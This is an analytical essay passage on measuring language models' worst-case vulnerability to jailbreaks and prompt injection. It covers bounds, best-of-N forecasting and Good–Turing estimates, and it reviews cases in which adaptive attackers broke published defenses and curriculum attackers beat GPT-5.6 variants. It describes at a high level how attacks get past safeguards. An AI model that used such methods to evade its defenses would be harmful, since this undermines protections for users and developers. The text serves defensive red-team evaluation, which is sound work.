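No developer can try them all. If a developer tests one attacker on a sample of goals $T$, then

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{g\in T} s(a,g) \;\le\; \max_{g \in T} s(a,g) \;\le\; V(b).$$

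Both the attacker's average success rate and its rate on its best goal are lower bounds on the worst case. A high rate proves that the target is at least that vulnerable, provided the judge is right. A low rate could mean that the target is strong or that the attacker is weak, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

Narrow training goals loosen the lower bound on worst-case vulnerability. If an attacker trained only to make a target leak files rarely changes the target's style, its success rate on style goals is still a valid lower bound, but it may be far below what an attacker trained on them would achieve. Training on more varied goals can tighten the bound, although an attacker that has practised every goal can still miss a strategy that works.

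### Averages, repeated attempts and zero successes

If an attacker always succeeds on one goal out of 25 and never on the others, its average success rate is 4%, but its worst-case success rate is 100%. Adding 75 goals on which it always fails lowers the average to 1% without making the target any safer.

Now suppose the attacker has a 4% chance of success on every goal at each attempt. The average is again 4%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at a goal is

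$$1 - 0.96^{50} \approx 0.87.$$

With 50 independent attempts per goal, this attacker would achieve about 22 of the 25 goals, while the one in the previous example would still achieve only one. If the attacker sends nearly the same text each time and the target responds consistently, 50 attempts may achieve little more than a single attempt would.

An attacker that never succeeds also leaves some uncertainty. After 256 failures, the highest success rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

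$$(1-p)^{256} = 0.05,$$

which gives a rate of about 1.2%. At that rate, the attacker would have about a 44% chance of at least one success in another 50 attempts. If it failed 256 times on each of 39 goals, a limit that holds for all 39 at once would be about 2.6%.

These limits apply only to the attacker that made the attempts. On Burzyński and colleagues' four hard goals, attackers trained directly against Gemma never succeeded, but curriculum-trained attackers succeeded up to 50% of the time. No number of further attempts by the directly trained attackers would have shown that other attackers could succeed this often.

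The highest rate a developer observes on any goal can also overstate that goal's true rate. If the true rate is 4% on all 25 goals and the attacker makes 50 attempts at each, there is about a 71% chance that at least one goal will show a rate of 10% or more. The developer should therefore make fresh attempts at the worst goal before reporting its rate.

### Predicting success with a larger budget

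Real adversaries may make far more attempts than a developer can afford to test. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict how many goals an attacker would achieve with more attempts. They assume that its success rates per attempt vary across goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $F_n$ is the share of goals still not achieved after $n$ attempts each, then for large numbers of attempts

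$$F_N \approx F_n \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ is small when many goals have success rates close to zero. Suppose an attacker has failed on 40% of its goals after 100 attempts at each. The formula predicts that after 1,000 attempts the attacker will still fail on about 16% of them if $\alpha$ is 0.4, and about 32% if $\alpha$ is 0.1.

Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They found that the ranking of attackers can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but a higher rate at 15. A developer who chooses an attacker by its single-attempt rate may therefore choose the wrong one for estimating the worst case.

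The beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted share of achieved goals always approaches 100%. If the target always refuses some goals, the prediction will be too high. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values describe one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of goals, and may change if the goals do.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead predict how effective the best prompt will be in a much larger collection. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the target misbehaves when it receives that prompt. A prompt that fails every time a developer tries it may still work once in 10,000 tries.

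Their method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above $\psi$ is close to a straight line once $\psi$ is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score $\psi_n$ that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds then satisfies

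$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line. A consequence is that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor.

For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 works once in 10,000 tries and the best in 1,000 works once in 1,000 tries. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a quarter, from about 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 will work about 0.6% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 2%. A developer that can measure probabilities as small as the first two could therefore predict a noticeable failure rate without seeing a single failure.

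Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts that a language model had written to request dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

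The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that adversaries do not adapt to the target. It also depends on the ten highest scores, which can change a lot from one sample to another. When a trained attacker writes the prompts, the forecast describes what would happen if that same attacker wrote many more. If the attacker repeats one template, its prompts might all score nearly the same. The forecast would then correctly show that the attacker has little to gain from more attempts, but a different attacker could still do much better.

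### Estimating strategies that have not appeared

Another way to extrapolate is to estimate how much of what could happen has not happened yet. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, applies this idea to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to find faults in software. Ecologists have a similar problem when they sample insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme treats each kind of program behavior as a species and uses the Good–Turing estimate,

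$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tests and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. The result estimates the chance that the next test will produce a new kind. The reasoning is that if many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all.

A red-teamer could apply this to attack strategies. If 200 successful attacks include ten strategies that appear once each, the estimated chance that the next success will use a new strategy is 10 / 200, or 5%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the estimate. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, its error is no more than

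$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, the error bound is about 36 percentage points with 200 attacks, which is too loose to be very useful, and about 5 points with 10,000. The bound holds for every possible distribution of strategies, so the typical error may be much smaller.

The estimate is most misleading for an attacker with mode collapse. The fixed template in Damianakis and Psounis's comparison used the same five techniques in all 98 of its successes, so $f_1$ is zero and so is the estimated chance of a new technique. That is accurate for the template, which will never use another technique, but a developer who applied the estimate to the target would wrongly conclude that there were no more techniques to find. The taxonomy-based attacker in the same comparison used 31 techniques successfully against that target.

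A varied attacker can look worse by this measure, because it keeps producing rare strategies. The estimate also depends on how the attacks are classified. If a developer counts every rewording as a new strategy, $f_1$ will be large, and if the developer labels every attack "impersonation", $f_1$ will be zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to kinds that have appeared fewer times than a chosen threshold. That could suit a developer who trains the target on the attacks, since the target may not learn a strategy from one example.

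The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that tests are independent draws from one unchanging source. An attacker violates this assumption while it is training, because each update changes what it writes next. Software testers have the same problem with greybox fuzzers, which use the results of earlier inputs to choose new ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the ordinary estimators substantially underestimate the risk for these fuzzers, because the chance of finding a particular error rises over time. A tester who relies on those estimators might stop when testing should have run orders of magnitude longer. *STADS* (2018) notes that such fuzzers can suddenly discover many new kinds at once.

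A red-teamer can avoid part of this problem by freezing the attacker before collecting the sample, but the estimate will then apply only to the frozen version. The judge also limits the result because, as Böhme points out, statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of failure that the checking program can recognize.

### Defenses that failed when attackers adapted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that low attack success rates can mislead. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had found success rates near zero, using fixed collections of attacks or automated searches that ignored how the defense worked. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, used much more computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most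 of the twelve.

Some of the defenses added instructions to the target's prompt, some trained the target on known attacks, some put a filter in front of it, and some relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. On the AgentDojo benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompt-based defenses, while an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. The most resistant of the four filters still let through 71% of attacks. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand, so careless judging can't explain the results.

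For Meta-SecAlign, one of the twelve, the lower bound on worst-case vulnerability varied widely between evaluations. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time in its original evaluation. AutoInject succeeded on about 22% of a difficult set of cases, and Nasr and colleagues' search reached 96%. The three evaluations used different cases, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the first was clearly a poor estimate of the worst case.

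Human attackers did even better in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants. The participants collectively broke every one of a selected set of scenarios and defenses, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. The human result takes the best of hundreds of attackers and the automated result comes from a single search method, so the two figures are a poor comparison of people with machines. The human result is a better approximation of the worst case, though, because the worst case is also a maximum over attackers.

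The attackers in these results could make many queries, and for the filters they also saw the filter's confidence score. Against MELON, one of the defenses with a hidden check, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know how the defense worked and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge. A developer could reasonably define the worst case for an adversary with less access, but Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't really secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

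This is about the choice of attacker, not the number of goals it trained on. Even an attacker trained on thousands of goals could have missed these weaknesses if it had trained against an undefended target and then attacked the defended one without adapting.

### GPT-5.6 after training against GPT-Red

GPT-5.6 is a useful case because OpenAI trained it on attacks from a strong, broadly trained attacker. Wallace and colleagues then had GPT-Red write new attacks for the 2025 competition's scenarios, and let it test drafts on each model first. GPT-Red's average success rate fell with each newer model from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% against GPT-5.6.

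Other tests were harder. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out from training one dataset from each main area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but the 4% figure alone would still give a much better impression of the model than these tests support.

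In a separate test of direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. This is a large improvement against one known exploit, but the test doesn't measure how many others remain.

Because GPT-Red helped train GPT-5.6, a low success rate for GPT-Red could mean either that GPT-5.6 learned to ignore instructions from untrusted sources in general or that it learned to recognize the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use. Testing on the stronger half of the attacks doesn't fully distinguish these explanations, since an attacker's strong and weak attacks may share strategies. Earlier versions of GPT-Red also contributed to every production model since GPT-5.2, so part of the steady improvement may come from familiarity with one family of attackers.

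The timing of the test also matters. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, but not GPT-5.6. In smaller experiments where an attacker and a target trained together, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip when the target learned to resist a strategy, then recover as the attacker found another. A test run right after the target's training may fall in one of these dips.

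Yin and colleagues' curriculum attacker, which trained directly against GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, did much better. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the same two versions under indirect attacks from GPT-Red. For comparison, the third column shows the highest share of scenarios that GPT-Red could be expected to beat at least once in ten independent attempts, given its average success rate.

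| Target | GPT-Red, average success | GPT-Red, at most, in ten attempts | Curriculum attacker, at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 26% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 29% | 45.0% |

The scenarios and test conditions differ, so the table can't show which attacker is better overall. But it does show that an attacker can succeed against these models far more often than GPT-Red did. Luna looks slightly more robust than Terra against GPT-Red, but much weaker than Terra against the curriculum attacker.

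Wallace and colleagues replayed the attacks that people had submitted in the 2025 competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them once the researchers had corrected one grading error. Because GPT-Red did not write these attacks, the result is good evidence that the model learned to resist more than GPT-Red's style of attack. But people wrote them for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6, and most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested had also done well on old attacks. GPT-Red's new attacks are adapted to GPT-5.6, but they are not independent of its training. A stronger test would have people, or an attacker from another developer, work against GPT-5.6 itself.

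The GPT-5.6 system card describes further testing by experts and external testers, as well as more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works broadly, so a search for one could miss an attack that works perfectly on a single goal, as in the example with 25 goals. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks over several turns than on other prompt injections. Its results are therefore a looser bound in those areas.

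### Whether tested categories predict untested ones

A developer could worry less about narrow goals if a target's vulnerability in one category predicted its vulnerability in the rest. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They sent 2,622 prompts in 12 categories, one of them harmless, to a large collection of models from 24 providers, then mapped the models so that those with similar answers were close together.

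To predict a model's attack success rate in one category, they drew the map using answers from another category and averaged the known rates of the model's five nearest neighbors. Whichever category they used for the map, the predictions were on average better than guessing the mean of all the models. Even a map drawn from answers to harmless prompts predicted about as well as one from a typical harmful category. Models evidently differ in general caution, which affects their answers to almost any prompt.

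This somewhat supports the view that a few goals are enough, but only for estimating averages. With five prompts from a new model, the best combination of methods estimated the overall success rate with an average error of about 11 percentage points. An error of that size could easily hide one category in 25 where an attack always works. The attacks were also fixed, so the results do not show how each model would do against an attacker trained to exploit it.

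The method also requires other models' results in the category it is predicting, so it can't predict results for a kind of goal that nobody has tested on any model. A developer that adds a special defense for one topic could make its model differ from its neighbors on that topic, even if its other answers remain similar.

Helm and colleagues found that categories with similar prompts tended to produce similar maps. A developer who can run only a few tests should therefore spread them over dissimilar categories, which also raises the effective number of goals.

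### What a developer can claim

A developer can confidently say that a target is vulnerable once an attacker has succeeded and someone has checked the result. It can also say that training reduced the success of particular attackers under particular conditions. For example, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in the scenarios of one competition, and more often against earlier models. This does not show that GPT-5.6 resists 96% of all prompt injections, or that its worst-case vulnerability is below 4%.

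Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can fail to break a defense but can never prove it robust. A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the attackers tried harder. A developer should therefore report the number of attempts per goal, what the attacker knew, and whether it trained against the final version of the target. The developer should also report the attacker's success rate for each goal, since an average can hide a goal on which the defense fails completely.

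Results from several different attackers are more informative than many extra attempts by one, and the highest of their success rates is the best available lower bound on worst-case vulnerability. The PIPETTE experiments by He and colleagues used a measure of this type. If a new attacker raises the maximum substantially, the earlier bound was loose and the developer has reason to keep looking. If several attackers built in different ways all fail, the developer has better evidence of robustness, but still no upper bound on vulnerability.

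A developer also has to decide what the target may do in the meantime. If even one successful attack would be unacceptable, as with deleting a customer's records, a low measured success rate doesn't justify giving the target that power without another safeguard. OpenAI plans to use GPT-Red alongside human and third-party testing, layered safeguards and monitoring, which is sensible when nobody can calculate the worst case. Developers should also date any figure they publish, because attackers will keep improving after the model is released.
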